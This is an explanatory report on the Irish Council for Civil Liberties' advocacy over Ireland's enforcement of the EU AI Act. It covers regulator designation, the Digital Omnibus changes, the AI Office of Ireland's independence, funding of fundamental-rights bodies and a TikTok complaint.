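# The Irish Council for Civil Liberties on Ireland's implementation of the EU AI Act

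## What must Ireland do under the AI Act, and what is ICCL's part in it?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is an independent human rights organisation based in Dublin and founded in 1976. Since July 2024 it has pressed the Irish government on how to enforce the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the EU's main law on AI systems, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of this work comes from ICCL Enforce, its unit for technology and data law. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at Enforce, is the main spokesperson on AI, and Joe O'Brien, ICCL's executive director, speaks for the organisation as a whole.

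ICCL, a civil liberties group, works on the design of regulators because a right against a company does little good if the responsible regulator never opens a case. Its usual example is Ireland's handling of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. ICCL presents Enforce as a unit that investigates, advocates and litigates, and its targets include "enforcers that fail to act" against technology firms. The AI Act gives ICCL another reason to care about regulators, because it protects fundamental rights largely through the mechanisms of product safety law. The official who can order a dangerous device off the market may therefore also have to act when a hiring system discriminates. Ireland's choices also affect people well beyond its own population, because many large technology companies have their European base there.

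### Why an EU regulation needs an Irish law

An EU regulation, unlike a directive, binds people and companies in every member state without any national act. Companies' duties under the AI Act were therefore part of Irish law before the Oireachtas (Ireland's parliament) voted on anything, as Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by parliamentary researchers for Oireachtas members. Each state must still set out in national law which body checks compliance, when its officers may enter a building, how they prove a breach and where a company can appeal. Without those rules, a developer in Dublin could break the AI Act and Ireland would have no procedure for fining it.

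The Act's duties depend on the harm a system could do. The original text of Article 5 bans eight AI practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. These bans, some of which have exceptions, have applied since 2 February 2025.

High-risk systems are lawful, but before selling them, providers must assess risks, govern their data, prepare technical documentation and build in human oversight. A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, for example on toys, lifts and medical devices. It covers AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III, which matters most for civil liberties, lists uses that threaten rights or safety whatever the product,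 including hiring and managing workers, education, critical infrastructure, policing, and migration and border control.

Systems such as chatbots have lighter transparency duties, which require that users be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, has little or no obligation under the Act. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath many chatbots and other products. The European Commission enforces that chapter through its AI Office in Brussels, which is a different body from the AI Office of Ireland.

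### The bodies and penalties each state must provide

The Act requires every member state to fill four roles. One body can hold more than one role, and Ireland's data protection regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), does.

| Role | Task | Original EU deadline | In Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (Article 70) | Checks AI systems on the market; can order changes, withdrawals or fines | 2 August 2025 | Nine bodies under regulations of July 2025, with more from 31 July 2026 |
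| Notifying authority (Articles 28 and 70) | Approves and oversees the independent bodies that certify certain high-risk systems before sale | 2 August 2025 | The Ministers for Enterprise and for Transport, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Commission for Communications Regulation |
| Single point of contact (Article 70) | Deals with the Commission, other states and the public | 2 August 2025 | The Minister for Enterprise at first; the AI Office of Ireland from 31 July 2026 |
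| Fundamental-rights authority (Article 77) | Obtains documents about high-risk systems in order to protect rights | 2 November 2024 | Nine bodies, including the DPC, the Ombudsman for Children and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) |

Besides naming a body, Ireland must give it adequate technical, financial and human resources under Article 70(3). The body must also have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of fields including AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. This gives ICCL a legal basis for its complaints about funding.

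Under Article 99, each state had to lay down rules on fines and other sanctions by 2 August 2025, notify them to the Commission, and make them "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The maximum fines are the same across the EU. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice. The limit is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities false information. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures in each case.

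The Act was originally due to apply in general from 2 August 2026, when the Annex III duties were also to begin. The duties for Annex I products were to follow a year later.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That timetable no longer holds. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council of the EU on 29 June. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, just ahead of the old August deadline. It made four changes to the calendar:

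- The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027.
- The duties for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028.
- Two new bans, on AI that generates intimate images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026.
- Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

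The high-risk rules do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. A police force or welfare office could therefore lawfully run an older system for years without the new safeguards.

The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states being late in setting up their national authorities. The deadlines for naming regulators and setting penalties did not change, so a state that had missed them was still in breach.

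The Omnibus also changed how fundamental-rights authorities get the documents that the Act obliges companies to keep. Under the original Article 77, they could demand these documents themselves. They must now request them through the market surveillance authority, which must hand them over without undue delay, getting them from the company first if necessary. Bodies such as IHREC keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but their access under the AI Act now depends on how promptly Ireland's market surveillance authorities act.

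For Ireland, the new Article 75 may be the larger change. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over the provider of an AI system when the same company or group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions are Annex I products, critical infrastructure, and some systems in policing, border control, finance and the courts. The AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot from a company that trains its own model, even if the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. An Irish regulator that suspects a breach in such a case can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office must answer within four months. National regulators still supervise employers, public bodies and other organisations that only use these systems.

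### Ireland's steps, and ICCL's, by date

Ireland chose a distributed model, in which existing sectoral regulators enforce the Act and one central body coordinates them. The EU did not prescribe this model, and Lynch and Davis note that Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency instead. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the government chose the model because it draws on regulatory experience that Ireland already has.

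| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | The department opens a public consultation on which bodies should enforce the Act |
| July 2024 | **ICCL** makes its first submission on enforcement |
| October 2024 | The government lists nine fundamental-rights authorities |
| 9 December 2024 | **ICCL Enforce** responds to the Commission's consultation on the definition of AI and the prohibited practices |
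| 7 February 2025 | **ICCL Enforce** comments on the Commission's guidelines on that definition |
| 4 March 2025 | The government adopts the distributed model; a press release the next day names eight regulators |
| 29 July 2025 | The official gazette carries notice of the designation regulations (S.I. 366 of 2025) |
| 4 February 2026 | The government publishes the General Scheme, its outline of the Bill; committee hearings begin |
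| February 2026 | **ICCL** responds to the General Scheme |
| 19 June 2026 | The government publishes the full Bill |
| 21 July 2026 | The President signs the Bill into law |
| 31 July 2026 | Almost all of the Act comes into operation |
| 5 August 2026 | News of the AI Office's board and chairwoman |

The Minister for Enterprise, Peter Burke, signed the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* on 25 July 2025, a week before the EU deadline. The regulations gave market surveillance duties to nine bodies, including the Central Bank and the DPC. That month the government also agreed to add five more. The new regulators on the department's September 2025 list were the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive, the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. Further authorities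 were not legally designated until the department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* took effect on 31 July 2026.

Parliament dealt with the Bill quickly. On 23 June, the day before the first debate, Lynch and Davis recorded that the committee which had held hearings on the General Scheme had yet to publish its report, and that a regulatory impact analysis did not appear to be publicly available. The Chartered Governance Institute (2026) dates the remaining stages in the Dáil, the lower house, to 30 June and the opening debate in the Seanad, the upper house, to 1 July. Neither house amended the Bill, which the law firm Matheson found "somewhat unusual" in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). In practice, anyone who wanted a different law, including ICCL, had to secure the change before 19 June.

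### What is in force

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* creates the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann) as a statutory body. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, the doctors' regulator. *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported the appointment of the Office's board on 5 August. Under section 9, the Office must coordinate the regulators, support their joint investigations, help them find technical and legal expertise, and promote AI innovation and literacy. It is independent in its functions, but the Minister can direct it in writing to follow government policy on AI in some of them. That power does not cover coordination, access to expertise or fines.

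The sectoral regulators hold the power to investigate companies, so McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) overstates the Office's role when it calls the Office the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland. Another law firm, William Fry, observed that the Bill drops earlier plans to make the Office a market surveillance authority. This seems to conflict with Article 70(2), which requires each state to choose a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact, because section 42 gives that role to the Office.

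Officers of the sectoral regulators can inspect premises, demand records and acquire products under a cover identity to test them. An officer who reasonably suspects a prohibited practice, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, can serve a prohibition notice, which can take a system off the market immediately. An appeal to the District Court does not by itself suspend the notice.

Fining a company takes longer. For most regulators, the officer first serves a notice of suspected non-compliance and considers the company's reply. With the regulator's consent, the officer then refers the case to the AI Office, which assigns an independent adjudicator. The company has at least 30 working days to make written submissions before the adjudicator decides whether there was a breach and what fine to impose. The decision takes effect only once the High Court confirms it. The Central Bank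 and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission instead use amended versions of their own sanctions procedures.

Coimisiún na Meán and the DPC could not use the adjudication route when the Act began. The department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* brought everything into operation on 31 July except the two lines of section 78 that list them among the regulators to which the procedure applies. The gap had little immediate effect for high-risk systems, because the duties for those systems begin only in December 2027. It mattered sooner for any banned practice within either body's remit, because national authorities could enforce the bans from 2 August 2026.

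The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said on 30 July that more legislation would follow in the autumn, partly to take account of the Omnibus. The Irish text dates from 19 June, ten days before the Council approved the Omnibus amendments, and the Oireachtas had passed it unchanged.

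## How does ICCL want the Act enforced, and how much of that did the government adopt?

ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) proposed a "part-distributed, part-centralised" structure for enforcing the Act. Existing regulators would continue to oversee the products they already knew, and a single central authority would handle most of the AI uses that threaten people's rights. Shrishak signed the submission on 16 July 2024, two years before the Oireachtas passed the law.

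### The structure ICCL proposed

ICCL wanted the existing market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act for Annex I products, so that the body checking medical devices would also check the AI inside them. For prohibited practices and Annex III systems, it wanted a "central and coordinating supervisory authority" and suggested the DPC for the role. That authority would bring cases itself and coordinate the other regulators.

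ICCL allowed two exceptions. If an Annex III sector already had a market surveillance authority, that body should enforce the Act there. ICCL cited advice from two Dutch regulators, who had included critical infrastructure among these sectors. In finance, including credit scoring, the authority could be the Central Bank or the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman.

ICCL also asked the government to name at least IHREC and the DPC as fundamental-rights authorities. It overstated the power of such bodies when it said they could require corrective action from companies, even over systems that had at first passed as compliant. Article 82 of the AI Act, which ICCL cites, gives that power to the market surveillance authority, which must first consult the rights body. IHREC can find that a system discriminates, but it needs another regulator to order a change.

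ICCL wanted market surveillance authorities to work closely with rights bodies and sector regulators during investigations. Confidentiality rules can stop one public body from sharing its findings with another, so ICCL asked for the Irish law to provide a legal basis for doing so.

ICCL's last structural demand was an advisory forum of trade unions, civil society organisations with expertise in rights, and people often affected by AI, such as teachers, artists and actors. Regulators would meet the forum regularly and hear about harms they might otherwise miss. ICCL distinguished the forum from the AI Advisory Council, which the enterprise department had already set up.

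### What ICCL added in October 2025

By the autumn of 2025 the government had chosen the distributed model, and the single point of contact was in the Department of Enterprise. O'Brien told the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the planned AI office should be an independent body with a dedicated budget and a commissioner, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025). The Department of Enterprise mainly supports business, so it is an awkward place for a body that coordinates the regulation of businesses.

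O'Brien also raised the state's own use of AI. ICCL wanted the government to explain how public bodies decide to use AI systems and how they will inform the people affected. It also asked for a central public register of every algorithmic system that public bodies use. This goes well beyond the AI Act, since the register would include a simple scoring rule that picks welfare claims for checking, even if the rule did not legally count as AI.

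The government's guidelines on AI in the public service did not mention the Public Sector Equality and Human Rights Duty, which legally requires public bodies to take equality and rights into account in their work. At the same hearing, IHREC called the omission "extremely concerning", the Law Society Gazette reported.

### Which regulator enforces what

The designation regulations of July 2025, S.I. 366, pair product regulators with the Annex I laws in a schedule, as the Irish Statute Book text shows. They name two more authorities by reference to Article 74 of the AI Act:

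- The Central Bank supervises high-risk AI that regulated financial firms use in direct connection with their financial services.
- The DPC supervises high-risk AI in policing, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for law enforcement, border management and justice.

The regulations do not mention Article 5, so they assign no particular regulator to enforce its bans. They name no regulator for hiring, education or access to public benefits, which are also Annex III uses. They do make the Minister for Enterprise a competent authority without stating a field, possibly as a fallback.

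The five bodies added later fill part of this gap. Under the General Scheme, Coimisiún na Meán covers AI in audiovisual media, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities covers energy, and the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) covers employment, according to Mondaq's *Ireland publishes blueprint for national AI enforcement*. The WRC's public guide, *WRC Role under EU AI Act*, adds that the WRC enforces certain bans at work, including the ban on systems that infer the emotions of workers or job applicants. ICCL wanted one enforcer, but Ireland has given at least some of the bans to the regulator for the setting where the practice occurs.

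None of the regulators specialises in education, so a body that mainly works in another field would have to handle the case if a university used AI to select students or a school used it to read pupils' emotions.

Accounts of the model give different totals for the number of authorities, mostly because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8 | The bodies named in the government's press release of March 2025 |
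| 9 | The market surveillance authorities in S.I. 366 as first made |
| 10 | Those nine plus the Minister for Transport, whose only role there is to approve certifiers for recreational craft and cableways |
| 13 | The full list without the Ministers for Enterprise and for Transport, which matches Mondaq's figure for sectoral authorities |
| 15 | All national competent authorities after the government added five more |

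The official figure is fifteen. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) used it in September 2025, and the WRC and an August editorial in The Irish Times (2026) used it after the law passed. Fourteen of the fifteen are market surveillance authorities. The AI Office of Ireland is not one of the fifteen.

### How independent is the AI Office?

EU law does not specifically require a national AI office, as Lynch and Davis point out, so the government did more than the minimum by creating one. The Oireachtas made the Office independent in law, but ministers can still influence it in several ways. The Office must follow the policy directions described earlier, which the Minister must put before both houses, and must "have regard to" the policies of the government and of any minister whose policies affect its work.

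The Minister for Enterprise appoints all seven board members and can remove a member if removal is "necessary" for effective oversight, after giving reasons and hearing the member's reply. The Oireachtas required the Minister to choose members recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body, but exempted the first board. The Minister could also pick the first chief executive. The board chooses later ones, with the Minister's consent.

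Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, chairs the Office's first board. Its other members include a principal officer at the Department of Enterprise, a board member of the state business agency Enterprise Ireland, two academics and two executives from private companies. The Irish Times listed nobody from a human rights group or a trade union, though Doyle also sits on the board of the Wheel, which represents charities. The principal officer's seat gives the Office's parent department a say on the board, but this does not show that the department interferes. Members must disclose material interests and take no part in decisions affecting those interests.

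The Office depends on the government for money. Each year the Minister for Enterprise may advance it a sum he sets with the consent of the Minister for Public Expenditure, and both ministers must also agree to staff appointments. The Office has its own accounts, but the Oireachtas did not guarantee it a minimum budget or multi-year funding. The chief executive may not give a parliamentary committee an opinion on the merits of government policy, and so could not tell it that a policy was weakening enforcement.

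The Office has most freedom in coordination and fines, where the Minister cannot direct it. But the market surveillance authorities, not the Office, investigate companies, so their independence is at least as important. ICCL's October 2025 demand did not cover them. They include the Minister for Enterprise and the Marine Survey Office, which is part of the Department of Transport.

### How ICCL's demands fared

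ICCL welcomed the General Scheme in February 2026 and said that the scheme had adopted most of the recommendations from July 2024, according to Irish Legal News' *More details about Irish implementation of EU AI Act*. It also said that it would analyse further how well the scheme would protect people's rights. The table compares ICCL's demands with the law as enacted.

| ICCL's demand | What Ireland did | Result |
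|---|---|---|
| **July 2024** | | |
| Existing product regulators enforce the rules for Annex I | Product regulators have this work | Adopted |
| One central authority for prohibited practices and Annex III | Sectoral regulators share the work; the DPC has policing, migration and the courts | Mostly rejected |
| Exceptions for finance and for sectors with their own authority | The Central Bank has finance, and sectoral supervision is now the general rule | Adopted |
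| IHREC and the DPC as fundamental-rights authorities | Both are on the list of nine | Adopted |
| Legal bases for sharing information | Regulators may sign agreements with each other and with rights bodies | Adopted, but voluntary |
| Advisory forum of civil society, unions and affected people | The only forum in the Act is for competent authorities | Not adopted |
| A central hub of technical experts and an independent expert pool | The AI Office must help regulators find expertise | Partly adopted |
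| A sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new AI) with its own unit and staff | The AI Office may set one up; the Act requires no separate unit | Partly adopted |
| **October 2025** | | |
| An independent AI office | A separate statutory body, with some ministerial control | Largely adopted |
| A dedicated budget | Ministers decide the sum each year | Partly adopted |
| A commissioner | A chief executive who answers to a board | Not adopted |
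| A public register of the state's algorithmic systems | A register mainly of incidents and banned practices | Not adopted |

Of ICCL's eight demands from July 2024, the government adopted four, partly adopted two, and refused or mostly refused two. "Most" is fair if the partial ones count. But the demands were not equally important. The main part of ICCL's plan was the central authority, and the government chose a different structure. The law also moved further from ICCL's proposal after February. As William Fry noted, the Bill dropped earlier plans to make the AI Office a market surveillance authority.

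The overlap between ICCL's proposals and the General Scheme doesn't show that ICCL persuaded the government. Article 74 of the AI Act already made product regulators and financial supervisors the normal choice in their fields, and the government had listed IHREC and the DPC as fundamental-rights authorities in October 2024, well over a year before the General Scheme.

ICCL succeeded most clearly on information sharing. Section 63 lets a market surveillance authority make an agreement with another such authority, the AI Office, a rights body, the police or the tax authority. The parties must publish the agreement, which must provide for exchanging information and allow one party to hold off on a matter while another deals with it. This can avoid duplicate investigations. The Oireachtas did not require any regulator to sign an agreement.

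The government adopted no equivalent of the advisory forum. The AI Office's board may appoint outsiders to its committees, so it could bring in unions and rights groups without new legislation, but it does not have to.

The missing register already matters in practice. In September 2026 ICCL criticised the Department of Justice for using AI to manage applicants' immigration status, and warned of "a real risk of harm" to vulnerable people (McNally, 2026, *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*). The register that the AI Office must keep would include such a system only if someone had to report an incident or a banned practice. The AI Act will separately require public bodies to record their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, but Article 49 puts entries on migration and policing in a section closed to the public. The register ICCL wanted would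 have covered the system from the start, whether or not it was high-risk.

### One hiring tool under both structures

Suppose a company sells Irish employers software that ranks CVs, and a rejected applicant suspects the software marks people down for career breaks. Ranking candidates is an Annex III use, so assume the high-risk rules have begun to apply in December 2027.

Under ICCL's plan, the central authority would take the case. If that were the DPC, it could also examine the tool under the GDPR, since CVs contain personal data, without passing evidence to another body. The central authority would consult the WRC about recruitment and IHREC about discrimination. The exception for sectors with their own authority would probably not apply, because ICCL listed employment regulators separately from market surveillance authorities.

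In the actual system, the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) is the market surveillance authority, but it directs AI Act complaints to the AI Office's form. The Office makes an initial assessment and can send the complaint to the WRC, but must tell the applicant in writing if it does. The WRC may then investigate, pass the complaint to another regulator, dismiss it as trivial or take no further action. Section 61 does not require the WRC to tell the applicant which it chose. The Data Protection Commission would still handle any breach of the GDPR.

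The law lets every market surveillance authority appoint officers to inspect premises and demand records, but the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) has said that additional legislation "in the coming months" will provide its supervision and enforcement powers. The duties for CV-ranking tools have not begun yet. But if the same software also judged applicants' emotions in video interviews, it could break a ban that already applies, and the WRC would need its powers now.

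IHREC might want the tool tested for bias. Under Article 77(3) of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority "shall organise" testing after a reasoned request from a rights body. The Irish version, section 59, is weaker. The WRC must consider the request and tell IHREC what it proposes to do, but it has to organise testing only if it has itself proposed that testing is needed. EU law prevails where the two conflict, but IHREC might have to argue the point first.

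If the employer were a bank, the case would probably stay with the WRC, because hiring is not directly connected with a financial service. If the seller had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the seller, and the WRC would supervise only the employer. The AI Office would normally supervise the seller even if Ireland had the central authority ICCL wanted.

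The applicant could not get compensation through an AI Act complaint under either structure, because such complaints concern the product and the market. She would need a separate claim to get a personal remedy, such as a discrimination claim, which the WRC also hears.

### The arguments for and against the distributed model

According to Mondaq, the government's case for relying on experienced regulators is that AI reaches almost every regulated industry, and the bodies already supervising those industries understand how it works in context. In the hiring example, the WRC already decides discrimination claims, so it should be better placed than a general AI regulator to recognise an unfair shortlist. ICCL accepted the same reasoning for products and finance, and it disagrees with the government mainly about the rest of Annex III and the bans.

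Compliance can also be simpler for a company in one sector, such as an energy firm, because it can deal with the regulator it already knows. This advantage is smaller for a developer that sells similar software in several sectors. A supplier of risk-scoring tools to employers, banks and the police could answer to the WRC, the Central Bank and the DPC, which might interpret the same duty differently.

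Coordination is supposed to prevent that. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said the fifteen authorities were due to meet in a National AI Implementation Committee in September 2025. The AI Office must now run a permanent forum for them, but it has no stated power to make a regulator open a case. If the WRC and the DPC each thought a complaint belonged to the other, the Office could bring them together but would have to persuade one of them to take it.

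A central enforcer would avoid some of these disputes and would see the same kinds of harm across many sectors. But if it were passive, it could leave most of Annex III and all the bans unenforced. This objection applies to ICCL's plan, which suggested the DPC as the enforcer, because the same submission complained of Ireland's "lethargic enforcement of the GDPR". However, ICCL offered the DPC only as an example and asked for investigative, sceptical regulators whatever the structure. Under the distributed model, a passive regulator mainly harms enforcement in its own sector, but there are fourteen market surveillance authorities to equip.

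## Were the regulators named in time and given enough money and expertise?

On 3 July 2025, a month before the EU deadline for naming regulators, ICCL wrote to the Minister for Enterprise, Peter Burke, and asked which Irish body would enforce the bans in Article 5. ICCL already had a case in mind about TikTok's recommender systems, the software that picks the next video for each user. It had obtained material on these systems and believed that they significantly harm children. But Shrishak (2025) told the minister in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* that ICCL could not file a complaint until the state decided who should receive it.

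### The TikTok complaint

ICCL relied on two of the Act's bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under both, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second ban suits a case about children better, since a regulator would not have to find that TikTok manipulated or deceived anyone. It would still have to find that the recommender distorted children's behaviour and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Keeping teenagers watching for longer than they intended might not be enough.

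ICCL had few other options under the AI Act, because recommender systems are not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. The Ombudsman for Children's Office told an Oireachtas committee in its submission, *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), that earlier drafts of the Act classed them as high-risk.

The material came from a lawsuit that fourteen US state attorneys general brought against TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. ICCL put an unredacted copy of a court filing on its website. The filing contains one side's allegations, which concern American law. ICCL takes the view that the same facts breach Article 5, but Shrishak cited no court or regulator that had reached that conclusion. The filing could justify an investigation, but a regulator would need its own evidence to find a breach.

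ICCL also told the minister that the bans would become enforceable with sanctions on 2 August 2025, which was only partly right. The Act's rules on penalties started to apply then, but the Article 85 right to complain to a market surveillance authority began a year later, along with most of the authorities' enforcement powers. If Burke had named a regulator the next day, it would not yet have had to handle ICCL's complaint, but it would have had a year to hire people who understand recommender systems. The choice of an Irish regulator now matters less for TikTok, because the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office authority over AI that is part of a very large platform.

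### What the government had settled by August 2025

In March 2025 the government listed eight bodies to enforce the AI Act but left the choice of a lead regulator for later, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Eight bodies named to enforce EU's AI Act* (2025). ICCL objected that the government had not assigned any of the eight to the Act's bans or to the Annex III uses.

Later in July, Burke answered a parliamentary question on the subject. By ICCL's account, he could not say who would enforce the bans, and he could name a regulator, the DPC, for only three of the eight Annex III areas. For the others, including education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, he answered "arrangements to be finalised".

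The three areas were almost certainly policing, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each state to give these areas to a data protection authority or to another body that meets the same EU conditions. This left Ireland little choice, and the government had not yet chosen regulators for the areas where it had more freedom.

The designation regulations of 25 July met the deadline but addressed only part of ICCL's complaint. Outside product safety, they covered only the areas overseen by the DPC and the Central Bank, so the bans still had no named enforcer.

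The additional authorities gained their legal role on 31 July 2026, two days before national authorities could start enforcing the bans. The gap therefore probably did not block any case that could otherwise have gone ahead. Five of these bodies had been on the government's list since 2025, so they had time to plan. But regulators find it harder to justify hiring specialists for a job they do not yet legally have.

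Ireland did better than many other states at meeting the formal deadlines. In September 2025, Euronews (2025) listed it as one of only seven countries that had published a single point of contact. That role was easy to fill, since Ireland gave it to the minister. Ireland also listed its fundamental-rights authorities on 31 October 2024, two days early, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*. Euronews (2025) reported that Italy and Hungary still had not listed theirs the following May. ICCL's criticism is therefore strongest on the lack of detail about who would do what.

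### The nine fundamental-rights authorities

The nine bodies do very different work, and most had little to do with AI before the government listed them. ICCL surveyed all nine about their resources in July 2025.

| Body | Main work | Reply to ICCL |
|---|---|---|
| An Coimisiún Toghcháin | Ireland's electoral commission | No reply |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Regulates broadcasting and online media | No extra funding |
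| Data Protection Commission (DPC) | Enforces data protection law | No reply |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Licenses and monitors activities that affect the environment | No extra funding |
| Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman | Handles complaints about financial firms and pension schemes | No extra funding |
| Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) | Protects human rights and equality | No extra funding |
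| Ombudsman | Handles complaints about public bodies | No extra funding |
| Ombudsman for Children | Promotes children's rights; handles complaints about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals | No extra funding |
| Ombudsman for the Defence Forces | Handles complaints from members of the armed forces | No extra funding |

Article 77 lets these bodies find out how a system works, but it does not let them fine a company or take a product off the market. Suppose a school uses AI to decide which children to admit, and the Ombudsman for Children suspects that the system disadvantages children with disabilities. The Ombudsman can ask for the documents that the AI Act requires, such as the provider's risk assessment and its description of the training data. If those documents do not show whether the system breaches fundamental rights, the Ombudsman can make a reasoned request for the market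 surveillance authority to test it. The Ombudsman for Children's Office understands that it must ask for the documents before it can request a test.

Much then depends on when documents count as insufficient. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Department of Enterprise about draft EU guidance on Article 77, proposed a broad definition. It would cover documents that leave out important facts, such as error rates for different protected groups, and documents that a lawyer without AI training cannot understand. IHREC also wanted rights authorities to take part at every stage of a test, so that the test addressed the suspected rights problem. Otherwise, an authority accustomed to product safety might check only whether the school's system gave consistent results, without comparing the results for disabled and non-disabled children.

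The market surveillance authority must also tell the rights authorities about serious incidents that involve fundamental rights, and inform and cooperate with them when it identifies a risk to those rights. IHREC asked for notice of the most serious incidents on the same or the next working day. It also wanted referrals before the market surveillance authority had decided whether to open a formal evaluation.

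### How the Omnibus weakened their access

The nine bodies were due to gain the power to demand documents directly from companies on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Omnibus replaced that power with requests through the market surveillance authority, so none of them ever had the direct power under the AI Act.

IHREC had argued against the change in December 2025. It warned that the market surveillance authority would become a gatekeeper that could delay requests, filter the information and threaten the independence of the rights authorities. The final text prohibits undue delay, which partly addresses this concern, but an understaffed authority could argue that a long delay was not undue.

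In the school example, the Ombudsman for Children would also have to find out which authority to ask, since no Irish market surveillance authority specialises in education. Because the minister had not made a decision as of July 2025, rights authorities as well as people with complaints could face delays.

Companies do not have to prepare most of the documents until the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, so the new access rules will matter more after that. Until then, the nine bodies will have less to request but more time to train staff. They may never get such documents for older systems that the high-risk rules do not cover.

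### What the survey does and does not prove

All seven bodies that replied to ICCL said they had received no additional funding since the government listed them. Some said the government had told them it did not intend to provide any, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*, which does not specify how many.

The basic finding is fairly reliable. Public bodies have an interest in asking for more money, but whether they have received any is a simple fact, and the government could easily have corrected a wrong answer. However, ICCL asked more than a year before the new powers began, and Irish governments normally present their budgets in October, so the answers cannot show what any of the bodies received for 2026 or 2027. A lack of extra money also does not affect all nine bodies equally, since the Environmental Protection Agency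 may see few AI cases while the Ombudsman for Children could see many.

ICCL's claim about expertise has weaker support. Shrishak said it was ICCL's "understanding" that none of the nine except the DPC had the necessary technical knowledge of AI. The DPC had not replied to the survey, so ICCL must have based that exception on something else. The Ombudsman for Children's Office later gave the wider claim some support, writing that bodies like itself would need to develop or buy in technical expertise.

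The argument also has a legal problem. Article 70(3), which Shrishak cited in the letter to Burke, requires adequate resources for national competent authorities, such as market surveillance authorities. The AI Act contains no equivalent guarantee for a body that is only a fundamental-rights authority. ICCL's best evidence therefore concerned bodies that the guarantee mostly did not cover. The DPC, the only body in the survey that already had both roles, did not answer.

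IHREC, Ireland's equality body, found another legal basis for its own funding in two 2024 EU directives, which require states to give equality bodies adequate staff, technical means and money. The directives do not help the Ombudsman for Children or the electoral commission.

### The expertise ICCL wanted

In its July 2024 submission, ICCL wanted every market surveillance authority, sector regulator and rights authority to have access to technical expertise. The central authority would employ enough experts to help them all, and a separate pool of independent technical, legal and rights experts would assist with specialised cases. The state would choose the pool's members openly and exclude anyone with an actual or apparent conflict of interest involving a regulated company.

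Section 58 of the Irish law lets a market surveillance authority demand a high-risk system's training data and source code, according to the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). An authority whose inspectors usually check lifts or toys would gain little from source code without someone who could read it. The conflict-of-interest rule might be difficult to apply in a small country, since many people with experience of large AI systems probably work, or have worked, for the companies under supervision. But an expert who hopes to return to one of those companies may hesitate to criticise it.

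In July 2025, ICCL also said that only one of the market surveillance authorities named by then, the DPC, had a mandate covering fundamental rights, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025). Ireland has since also named the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears discrimination claims. The product regulators would still need to learn to recognise discrimination, and ICCL suggested in 2024 that they learn this from the rights authorities.

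The government wants regulators to share scarce expertise through the AI Office of Ireland, which can also hire consultants. But the Office may be a weaker hub than ICCL wanted, because it has no market surveillance role of its own and so has less reason to employ people who can analyse how an AI system works.

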